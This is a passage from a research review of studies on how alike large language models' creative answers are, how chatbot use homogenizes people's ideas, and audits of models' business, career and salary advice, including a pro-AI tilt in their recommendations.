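Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared models with people, which the metaphor studies had not done. An earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), describes the design. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to people recruited online, and kept the results of 102 people after excluding 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. One test is to list unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. Another is to start from a given word, such as "snow", and write a chain of up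 to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. The last is to name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

Wenger and Kenett joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded it and compared it with the texts of other participants. Because the answers are single words or short phrases, style affects the comparison less than it would with metaphors or essays. For the statistical tests, they kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that similarities between closely related models could not produce the result.

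Individual models scored as high as people or higher on originality, but on all three tests their answers were more alike than the people's. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that models from the same company resembled one another even more. These findings are consistent because an idea that is unusual for a person can be routine for a chatbot. A user who reads a single answer can see that it is original, but not that other models give similar ones.

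In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts for a single word, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. A program could compare the answers by checking whether the words matched, so the study didn't need embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. The most common answer made up 58% of the total in the median category, and at least 80% in 28 of the 96 categories. The prompt "Pick a word" allows any word in English, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity", followed by "apple" at about 5%.

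Even models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree with one another. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were "mustard", and of those that named an inventor other than Edison, 95% were "Tesla".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates from a psychological study around 2004. The top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When naming trees, 31% of the students said "oak" first. When naming fruits, 14% said "orange" first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

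Each student counted once but each model counted up to eight times, so Parikh repeated the comparison with one vote per model, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Words that at least one student had also given received 92% of the models' votes. The models therefore mostly gave a small subset of the students' answers.

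The students had a somewhat different task, since they listed as many examples as they could. They were also a narrow group, which can make people look more uniform than they are. When naming a country, 66% of the students said the United States, where they lived, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. A more international group would probably have given more varied answers, which would have widened the gap between people and models in the other categories.

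Models repeat their top answer far more often than word frequency would predict. Parikh calculated what would happen if a program drew from the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. The top answer would have made up 12% of responses on average, compared with the actual 63%. Models also don't simply pick the most common word. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but models offered it as a vegetable only 4 times in 828.

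The one-word limit doesn't cause the agreement either. When Parikh removed it, "oak" still came first in 95% of the replies. But the limit can change which answer is most common. When asked for a painter, models limited to one word usually named Picasso, while the most common choice in free replies was Vincent van Gogh.

The census gives the most easily checked evidence that different models converge on the same answers, but naming a tree is very different from proposing a traffic policy, and it does no harm if every chatbot says "oak". The results matter for option sets if models also favor one answer when some answers are better than others, which a one-word test cannot establish.

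### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, looked for a trend in how similar models are, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and a test of unusual uses for ten objects, then compared models that different companies released around the same time. On the unusual uses, the mean distance between models (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

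The direction was the same in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different random choice of models to represent the companies. But the researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text, so if newer models write lists of more similar length and format, that would also show up as convergence.

Parikh's census, which is not affected by formatting, gives more mixed results. It scores each model, in bits, by how unlikely its answers are among those of all the other models. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit, one that makes up a quarter scores 2, and each further halving adds 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.00. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30, partly because some of its answers were wrong, such as "barometer" when asked for a kind of weather.

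In four of six major families (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen), models became more conventional from one release to the next. Anthropic's models also did until the Claude 5 generation, when several became less conventional. When Parikh separated small models from large ones, the six families together showed no clear trend.

DeepSeek V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Both versions descend from the same base model, so the difference must come from later training. Developers can therefore alter a high rate of repetition without a new base model, whether or not they intend to.

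### Randomness and rewording

Users and developers can also raise the temperature when they make a request, but this adds little variety before the text breaks down. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o propose 990 fitness products and counted how many combinations of the study's categories the ideas covered. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the count from 89 to 97, while 990 ideas from people covered more than 200. At a temperature of 2, much of the output was too garbled to classify. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett had the same problem.

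Many services also don't apply the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all randomness, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model, varied as much as before.

Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called *min-p*, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. This allows a higher temperature without producing nonsense. With min-p and a temperature of 2, fewer pairs had a similarity above 0.9, but 61% were still above 0.8. They took this as a sign that sampling methods alone would not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p was a poor test case because, in their reading of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, it had never increased variety. They argued that its failure is therefore weak evidence about other methods.

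They instead tested five rewordings of the request, including the poet prompt described earlier, on 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés, and another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. It remains uncertain how many new ideas the rewordings added.

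Models asked for something unusual can also converge on a new common answer. In an earlier round of Parikh's census, with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different fruits and "Name an unusual fruit" produced twelve. Durian made up 44% of the answers to the second prompt and rambutan 34%. A user who sees "durian" may well think the model searched widely, even though durian was the most common answer.

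### New ideas in the same direction

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, tested prompts for variety on tasks closer to real planning. They wrote 81 design briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures. The subjects included an irrigation system, messages for a political campaign and ways to promote diversity at a university. They made further versions of each brief by adding adjectives that were traditional, atypical or surprising for its subject. Five models answered the briefs under 25 prompts. Two prompts simply asked for ideas. Most of the others followed methods people use to stimulate creativity, such as brainstorming and TRIZ, a system of inventive principles from engineering. The researchers designed four more specifically for language models.

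The study measured novelty as an idea's distance from those the plain prompts produced. All the creativity methods increased it. Short prompts that asked for "wild" or unconventional ideas often did better than elaborate ones that led the model through every step of a human method. One prompt designed for models had the model generate ideas, sort them into categories, and then find ideas outside those categories.

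Different models nevertheless gave similar answers to any given prompt, and the most frequent words in each model's ideas were heavily skewed toward digital technology. Low variety and slant can thus occur together, and asking for novelty may not fix either. For example, a hypothetical list for the irrigation brief might contain a phone app, soil sensors, a drone and software that predicts rain. The list would score well on many measures of variety, and a request for something wilder might add a swarm of smaller drones. It would still lack terraces, a rota for sharing water and crops that need less water. Asking a second chatbot with the same slant would not help much.

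The evidence for this slant is weaker than the evidence for repetition. It consists of lists of the 100 most frequent words for each model, and no human designers answered the same briefs for comparison. Some briefs were also about digital tasks, such as buying a train ticket online. The smart kettlebell and smart jump rope from Deng and colleagues' study fit the pattern, but two examples cannot show how strong it is.

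*IDEAFix* also found that surprising adjectives in the prompt made the ideas more novel but made the ideas within each list more alike.

### Different starting points

Deng and colleagues offer an explanation for this trade-off. A pool of ideas from many sessions can lack variety because the sessions all start in the same place, or because each stays close to where it started. Psychologists call the second tendency *fixation*. It also affects people, such as product designers who keep borrowing from an example they have seen.

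A group of people can suggest more varied ideas than a language model because its members start from different experiences. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows bird migration, and a programmer who hates exercise might think of a game. A language model has read about both birdwatchers and programmers, but with the same prompt, it draws its ideas from the same probabilities in every session.

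To separate the two effects, Deng and colleagues first looked only at each session's first idea. The first ideas of ten people, chosen at random from the 99 in the study, covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. The researchers then measured fixation by how quickly new categories appeared as a list grew. People and GPT-4o were almost identical, each adding about 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible three. GPT-4o's lists were therefore about as varied as a person's, and the pool was narrow mainly because so many lists began alike, which a user could not detect from a single list.

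To keep sessions from all starting at the same point, Deng and colleagues gave each one a different *persona*, a short description of someone whose perspective the model should take. They drew 99 ordinary personas at random from a public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a father who appreciates ballet. They also compiled 99 creative personas, mostly well-known fitness entrepreneurs such as Phil Knight of Nike. The ordinary personas produced more varied ideas with GPT-4o, possibly because texts often mention famous founders together, so their names lead a model to similar ideas.

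To counter fixation, the researchers prompted the model step by step to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expand them into full ideas. Short titles give the model less text to imitate when it writes later ideas.

The table shows how many of the 810 possible category combinations appeared in up to 990 ideas from each condition. Ideas from people given no special instructions covered 208 combinations.

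| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Step-by-step | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and step-by-step | 264 | 274 | 263 |

All three models exceeded the human figure when ordinary personas were combined with the step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step procedure did not help people. When 83 people wrote short ideas and then revised them to be more different, they reached 184 combinations, compared with 196 for a group of the same size that didn't use the procedure. GPT-4o reached 240 with the combined prompt in the same number of sessions.

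This is strong evidence that a model's usual lack of variety does not reflect a lack of available ideas. It is less certain that the model surpassed people. On one embedding measure, the human ideas remained the most varied, though that measure also reflects wording, which varied more among people. The study covered a single kind of product and did not test whether the additional ideas were useful or feasible. The step-by-step prompt also asked for all ten ideas at once, while the sessions without it produced one idea at a time. When the researchers removed this difference, combining the prompt with personas still gave the most varied ideas, but by a smaller margin over personas alone. In other brainstorming experiments, groups of simulated personas have done worse than human groups.

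The first ideas from ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three models, covered only 4.2 categories on average, the fewest of the three. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so the sessions started with almost the same idea. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 9.1, slightly more than GPT-4o, which suggests that repetition differs between developers and does not simply increase with every new model.

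More reasoning alone is not enough to make answers more varied. Of 25 models in Parikh's census that could answer with or without built-in reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it, and the average score fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54. The instruction to make the ideas different, together with the short titles, probably explains why Deng and colleagues' prompt helped.

The best prompt also depends on whether the variety is needed across many sessions or within a single list. A city that runs a hundred sessions could give each one a different persona, such as a bus driver, a shopkeeper or a parent who cycles to school, and pool the results. An official who reads only one list gains nothing from differences between sessions, and an ordinary persona would make that list less varied. With GPT-4o, ordinary personas reduced the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 0.88. The step-by-step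 prompt without a persona raised it to 1.35, the highest of any condition tested with that model.

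## Experiments with people who brainstorm with a chatbot

Repeated sampling shows what models produce when nobody edits the results. A person who asks a chatbot for ideas can discard some, change others and add her own, which might restore the variety that the model lacks. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to do a creative task with or without a model, then compare the variety of each group's combined output.

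These experiments compare whole groups because each person's list can grow while the lists become more alike. Suppose three city officials each think of two traffic measures on their own, and all six are different. With a chatbot, each official lists four measures, but they are the same four. Each list is twice as long, but the group has gone from six different measures to four. *Homogenization* means that a group's ideas become less varied because its members use the same tools.

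Most of these studies measure homogenization with embeddings. They calculate the cosine similarity between each text and the average embedding of the other texts in its group, and average these similarities. The result is higher than the mean pairwise similarity of the same texts. In a large group of texts that are all equally alike, it is roughly the square root of the pairwise figure, so a pairwise similarity of 0.81 becomes 0.90.

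### The first experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote without help, some could click a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. They could not copy and paste the ideas or change the prompt. Of the writers who had the button, 88% used it.

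Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had received help. They rated stories 5.4% higher for novelty than unaided stories when writers could get one idea, and 8.1% higher when writers could get five. Ratings for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher in the same two groups. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, and those with high scores gained almost nothing.

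The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity to the average was about 90 for unaided stories. It was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five, a rise of about 1%. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% because they divide them by the range of scores among unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. The increases are statistically clear, but we can't tell from them whether a reader would notice the difference.

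Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were also closer to the model's ideas, so the writers probably anchored on what they read. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gets better ratings by using the model, but the collection of stories becomes narrower as more writers use it.

This experiment collected one story per writer, so it could not show whether each person's own thinking had narrowed. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, therefore collected many ideas from each person. They recruited 36 people and analyzed the results of 33. Participants had eight minutes for each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with or imagining life if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for two of the tasks. For the other two, they used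 Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with instructions such as "Turn it upside down".

With ChatGPT, participants listed about 15% more ideas than with the cards, covering about 27% more categories. Each person's ideas varied about as much as with the cards, but ideas from different people were more alike. Their average distance from the group's average was 0.24 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.28 with the cards. Anderson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had not made individuals fixate on one line of thought, but had given different people similar ideas. Deng and colleagues later found the same pattern in models working alone, whose sessions tended to begin alike. It probably also mattered that 31 of the 36 participants pasted the task directly into the chatbot.

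The evidence from this experiment is weak. The group difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.038), and the number of ideas that nobody else had given did not clearly differ between the tools. No participants worked without a tool, so the cards may have increased variety rather than ChatGPT reducing it.

The researchers had thought the cards might make people's ideas more alike, since the deck contains a small set of fixed texts. They suggest the cards did not have this effect because people have to work out what "Turn it upside down" means for a stuffed toy, and they do so in different ways. A chatbot's suggestion needs no such interpretation. Participants took 64% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used the cards and 48% when they used ChatGPT.

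### The brick and the fan

In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School published a study of homogenization in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reanalyzed answers that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung had collected to test whether ChatGPT makes people more creative. Lee and Chung had assigned people to use ChatGPT, a web search or only their own ideas for everyday creative tasks, such as finding a gift for a teenage niece (Pett, 2025, *ChatGPT's Creative Side*).

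Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reproduced Lee and Chung's analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. They describe six experiments in which raters, judging answers one at a time, found those written with ChatGPT significantly more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch studied how much people's answers differed from one another. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton center where Meincke and Terwiesch work, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the people who worked without ChatGPT was unique.

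An idea counts as unique only if it overlaps with no other idea in the set, which becomes less likely as the set grows. If each pair of ideas independently had a 2% chance of overlapping, about 83% of ideas would be unique in a set of 10, but only about 14% in a set of 100. The 94% therefore does not mean that nearly everyone had the same idea. The nine identical names are easier to interpret, because nine people are very unlikely to invent the same name by chance.

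The drop in variety extended beyond the toy. Across five experiments, the researchers made 45 statistical comparisons between ideas from ChatGPT users and those from the other groups. In 37 of them, the ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that the pattern held with other measures of similarity. However, the 45 comparisons are not all independent, since many must reuse the same answers.

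One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in the variety of ideas. The researchers attribute this to a "ceiling effect", meaning that the task was so constrained that ideas could hardly vary. If almost everyone working alone already gives one of three answers, a chatbot has little variety to remove. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the task with looser constraints.

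The users contributed to the sameness because they often typed similar prompts. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), a news report on the research, GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's. Meincke recommended that teams start with their own ideas and then use several models. Using several models may help less than it seems to, because different models often give similar answers.

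### Who leads the conversation

If homogenization happens because people adopt finished ideas, a chatbot that provides fewer finished ideas should cause less of it. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 people, who had to find new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Some had no model. The others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

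- **Rewriting.** Participants typed an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a full proposal, which they could edit.
- **Suggestions.** The model offered three alternatives to a participant's idea and then three ways to develop it, and the participant did the writing.
- **Questions.** The model supplied facts about car parts and analogies from other fields, then asked questions to help participants develop the idea they had chosen.
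- **Plain chatbot.** Participants could chat with the model as they liked.

Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated each idea for originality and usefulness. The table shows the average rating and the average distance from other participants' ideas, where a greater distance means more variety.

| Condition | Distance from the group's average | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
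| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 |
| No model | 0.343 | 2.68 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas on average but also the least varied. Questions led to significantly more variety than rewriting, and to better ideas than working alone. To see why, the researchers read 20 conversations from each condition that used a model. In the rewriting condition, 90% of these participants simply accepted the model's version. In the questions condition, one participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After reading in the model's reply that the cameras can see in low light and infrared, the participant developed the idea into a security system that detects threats.

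Maier and colleagues also argue that questions can make people's ideas more varied than they were at first. Their evidence is each idea's distance from the average of the group's initial ideas, which rose by 0.07 with questions and fell by 0.09 with rewriting. But ideas can all move away from their starting point in the same direction. If the model's remark about infrared had led every participant from video calls to security cameras, the distance would have risen while the ideas became more alike. The distances in the table avoid this problem because they are between final ideas.

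The variety of answers from users of the plain chatbot surprised the researchers. They suggest that some of these participants ignored the task's constraints, and an embedding measure counts off-topic answers as variety.

In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students that would cost less than £40. Questions again led to more varied ideas than single-step rewriting, but many of the other results changed. In a new condition, the model rewrote ideas over several steps, and the results were not clearly less varied than those from questions. Suggestions, which had narrowed people's ideas in the car task, now led to more variety than either form of rewriting. The plain chatbot led to more variety than questions did. Single-step rewriting therefore seems to reduce variety reliably, but the best alternative seems to depend on the task.

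*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared strategies for getting more varied product ideas. Having a person identify the problem and a model propose the solution came second among all of them. If the topic were traffic, for example, one official might ask how to help people who miss the last bus, and another might ask about delivery vans that block the street. They would probably get different lists, even from a model that repeats itself.

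### Ten personas instead of one

Another way to reduce homogenization is to give people more varied ideas to start with. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) pointed out that in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every writer on a given topic had received answers to the same prompt. Wan and Kalman sent GPT-4 one of those prompts 30 times, and the resulting plots had a mean pairwise similarity of 91.0 on a scale from 0 to 100.

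They then used a model to create ten detailed personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. One was Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy and technology. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots as each persona. Similarity averaged 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. The personas made the plots more varied, but they may not explain the whole drop from 91.0. The first 30 plots came from another model in separate requests, while each persona's plots came from a single request, in which a model can avoid repeating itself.

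In the second part of the study, 97 people wrote stories with no plot, one plot or up to five plots, drawn at random from all 300. Similarity to the average was 90.6 without a plot, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five, and none of these differences was significant. In a second analysis, based on pairs of stories, there was significantly more variety with one plot than with none, but the difference was not significant in a more cautious version of that analysis.

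Wan and Kalman acknowledge that their sample was small and call the study a proof of concept. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one plot runs from about −1.4 to +0.5 points, so an increase as large as the 0.87 points in the original experiment is unlikely with these plots.

A more serious weakness is that no group received plots from the original prompt, so although the personas may have prevented homogenization, the newer model or the different participants may also have contributed. Readers also did not rate the stories, so the study cannot show whether the personas preserved the quality gains that Doshi and Hauser found.

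### Writers with different native languages

Variety also depends on who is in the group. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 318 native English speakers and 326 native speakers of 34 other languages. Each person wrote metaphors in English for four experiences, including the most boring class they had attended and the messiest room they had lived in, by completing the sentences "It feels like…" and "This is because…".

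One group of participants wrote metaphors without a model. A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received five possible explanations for each. The table shows how similar the metaphors, excluding explanations, were to their group's average, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Condition | Native English speakers | Other writers |
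|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Model suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Model suggests only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Writers became more alike when the model suggested metaphors, but hardly changed when it suggested only explanations. Non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers in two of the conditions. Dong and Yakura describe this advantage as undetectable when the model suggested metaphors, but a direct test of whether the gap had shrunk was not significant, so the results don't establish that it did.

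Non-native speakers who used the model could work in their native language and have the model translate their answers into English. The 84 who did so had the most varied metaphors, with a similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. The difference between the two non-native groups is small, and because participants chose which language to use, the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is a reason to run a randomized test, which would be cheap.

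When the researchers analyzed the metaphors together with their explanations, texts by writers who had received only explanations from the model were also more alike than those by unaided writers. Dong and Yakura conclude that this kind of help leaves ideas varied but makes the way people express them more uniform. However, the model supplied complete explanations, not just better wording, so the reasons people gave may have converged too.

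The study found the same dilemma as the story experiment. The 351 raters, who did not know how the metaphors had been produced, gave higher scores for aptness and explanation to those written with the model's suggestions. The suggestions also raised scores for novelty and surprise, but only for writers who were native speakers. The gains in novelty and surprise were largest among the weakest metaphors.

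### Simulated writers

Dong and Yakura also tested whether models could replace the writers. They created a persona for every participant from background information such as age, education, income, native language and political views. Three models then wrote metaphors as these personas. Every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group, including the people who had received metaphors from GPT-4o. The most varied simulated metaphors, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the variety of the unaided writers' metaphors.

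Having some personas write in their native languages and translate the results increased variety but did not close the gap with the human groups. Raising the temperature did not close it either. GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 came closest of all the simulations, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

These results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues. In their study, ideas for fitness products generated with personas were as varied as people's ideas, and more varied than people's when the personas were combined with a step-by-step prompt. At least four differences between the studies could explain this.

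One difference between the studies is how they measured diversity. Deng and colleagues counted combinations of categories, while Dong and Yakura used embeddings. Embeddings are sensitive to wording, and they exaggerated the gap between people and a model in the fitness study. The conflict may therefore be smaller than it looks. But varied wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the metaphor study, because its main analysis used only the short metaphors, which leave little room for differences in style.

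The instructions also differed. The step-by-step prompt asked for ideas that differed from one another, while each persona in the metaphor study wrote one metaphor per experience. Dong and Yakura write that they made every choice in the simulation's favor, but they did not try a prompt that asked for different ideas. The instructions cannot be the whole explanation either, since ordinary personas matched people in the fitness study without such a prompt.

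The choice of personas may matter more. The metaphor study described people mostly by demographic facts, while the fitness study used personas such as an award-winning ink chemist. An unusual job probably affects a model's output more than an income bracket does.

Finally, the tasks drew on different knowledge. A model's training data includes text about many fitness products. A person describing the messiest room she has ever lived in can use a memory that nobody else has, and the personas contained no such memories.

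A test of which difference matters would use the fitness study's personas and prompt for the metaphor task and score the results with both measures. Until someone runs it, the claim in the metaphor study's title that models "cannot simulate" human diversity is too broad. With good prompts, models can match people on the range of product types, but they have not yet done so on metaphors drawn from personal experience.

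### From experiments to real choices

In most of these experiments, researchers decided who would use a model, whereas people normally decide for themselves. This may not matter much for variety. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), participants could accept or decline a model's help. The group's variety was close to that of a group made up of people assigned to work with or without the model, in the same proportions as those who had accepted or declined.

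The participants also usually worked alone, while a city's transport team would discuss its ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people working in groups made significantly more unique guesses when the groups included AI agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5. Homogenization among people who work alone may therefore not occur in groups whose members respond to one another.

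*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most studies of homogenization, a person is in charge of the whole task and the model assists. These studies are weaker evidence about workplaces where a model writes the proposal and a person only approves it. The passive acceptance in the rewriting condition suggests that variety could decrease more in those workplaces.

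The tasks were also short, and participants had little at stake. Doshi and Hauser's writers produced eight sentences and earned nothing extra for a better story, and the people who designed a toy with a brick and a fan didn't have to build it. An official who must defend a traffic plan in public has more reason to look beyond a chatbot's first list, although a tight deadline might discourage her from doing so.

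The main experiments gave people GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, all released by April 2025. Newer models could do better or worse.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they end when people submit their ideas, before anyone chooses one and sees how it works out. They show that people who use the same chatbot often propose similar things, but not that they go on to make worse decisions. If a hundred cities adopt the same bus lane design because a chatbot suggested it, and it works in most of them, their residents may be better off than if each city had invented its own mediocre plan. They would be worse off if the shared idea was poor, or if it replaced a measure that suited their streets better.

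## Audits of business, career and product advice

Similar answers matter more when people ask a chatbot what to study, where to invest or which drill to buy than when they invent toys from a brick and a fan, because some options suit them better than others. Researchers test this advice with *audits*, in which they send ordinary requests to many models, vary the wording and the details about the person asking, and record which options appear and in what order.

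Good advice should often change when the person's situation changes, but it should stay the same when only the wording of the request changes. If a model recommends the same laptop to a video editor and to a student on a tight budget, the recommendation probably does not suit one of them.

### Strategy advice

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to settle common business dilemmas in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma had two sides, such as long-term or short-term growth, or augmenting workers with technology or automating their jobs. The models usually favored the same side. They leaned toward the long term and toward augmentation, and tended to treat "commoditization" as outdated.

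The models often kept this preference when the researchers reworded the request or asked for pros and cons. The company's circumstances also made little difference. Levina writes in her summary, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, that the models chose the same fashionable strategies "almost uniformly", whatever the context.

The favored side could still be right on average. Suppose augmenting workers is the better choice for 70% of companies, and a request doesn't indicate which kind of company is asking. An adviser who always recommends augmentation is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for one who recommends it at random in 70% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Giving everyone the same answer can therefore be the best policy when requests contain little information.

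The finding about context is therefore more worrying than the uniform answers. A good adviser would notice that a company two months from running out of cash has a strong reason to favor the short term. The researchers expected advice based on the details to vary between companies, but it would vary only if the details favored different sides. To show that the models were wrong, researchers would need cases with a known right answer, such as companies whose later results are on record.

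The two-way choice may also have exaggerated the lean, as forced choices do in political tests. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of picking one. The researchers still consider models useful for generating alternatives and finding blind spots, and they suggest that managers who know about the lean should argue against it.

### AI as the recommended option

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, studied whether models favor artificial intelligence when they give advice, a bias that can be partly checked against existing records. They examined how often AI appears in the advice separately from whether models overrate it.

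To measure how often AI appears in models' advice, the researchers wrote 100 prompts about investments, fields of study, careers and startups. Each area had five questions, each worded five ways, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" and "Name the five strongest skills to learn these days". Eleven models without web access each answered every prompt with a ranked list of five. A program then searched the 1,100 lists for explicit terms such as "AI", "machine learning" and "prompt engineering", so an entry such as "data science" did not count.

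| Area | Lists that include AI | Average rank when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |
| All | 75% | 1.23 |

Models thus usually put AI first when they included it. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite 4.1 to 86% for Google's Gemma 4. Granite nevertheless gave AI the best average rank of any model, 1.04, so a comparison by rank alone would have made the model that included AI least often appear to favor it most.

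Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" and reserve the word "bias" for their other experiments, because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear in such a list. AI may well be a good thing to study, but the questions also made it a likely answer. Two of the five startup questions asked for software ideas, where an AI product is an obvious answer. Every prompt asked for the best, top or most promising options at present, and the researchers cite concurrent work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. A more open question, such as "What could I study?", might lead models to recommend AI less often.

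#### Salaries

The researchers tested the models' salary estimates against applications that American employers filed to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. They matched jobs with AI titles to jobs without them by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, which gave 2,004 records. A language model identified the AI titles, and a human expert who did not see its labels agreed with 190 of 200. The eleven models estimated each job's salary from its title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions.

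On average, the estimates were 11.0% above the recorded wage for AI jobs and 3.5% above it for other jobs, a gap of 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 6.2 to 8.8). The gap was positive for every model, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

AI jobs might differ from their matches in other ways, so the researchers also tested the effect of the title alone. In 495 pairs, they combined both titles with both sets of job details and asked for a wage estimate for each combination. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, while recorded wages in these pairs were only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs. The ratio of AI to non-AI wages was therefore about 7.3% higher in the estimates than in the records (1.102/1.027).

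This is strong evidence that an AI title raises a model's salary estimate, but weaker evidence that the estimate is wrong. The recorded figure is the *prevailing wage*, the typical pay for an occupation in an area, which is the legal minimum for H-1B workers. The prompt asked the models for the salary, which can be higher. If employers pay AI specialists further above the prevailing wage than they pay other staff, part of the 7.5-point gap reflects a real difference in pay. Matching the jobs by occupation, state and wage level also meant that the records could show little of any AI premium. Repeating the analysis with the pay that employers offered, which is in the same government files, would be a useful check.

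#### Degrees

The third experiment has a firmer benchmark, the number of degrees and other credentials that American colleges awarded. The researchers compared AI programs with programs in 15 related fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity. They matched 608 annual records by year, award type, region, college type and size, and the previous year's total. They gave the models the previous year's number, where one existed, and had them estimate the new one. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates were 28.5% higher for AI programs than for the others.

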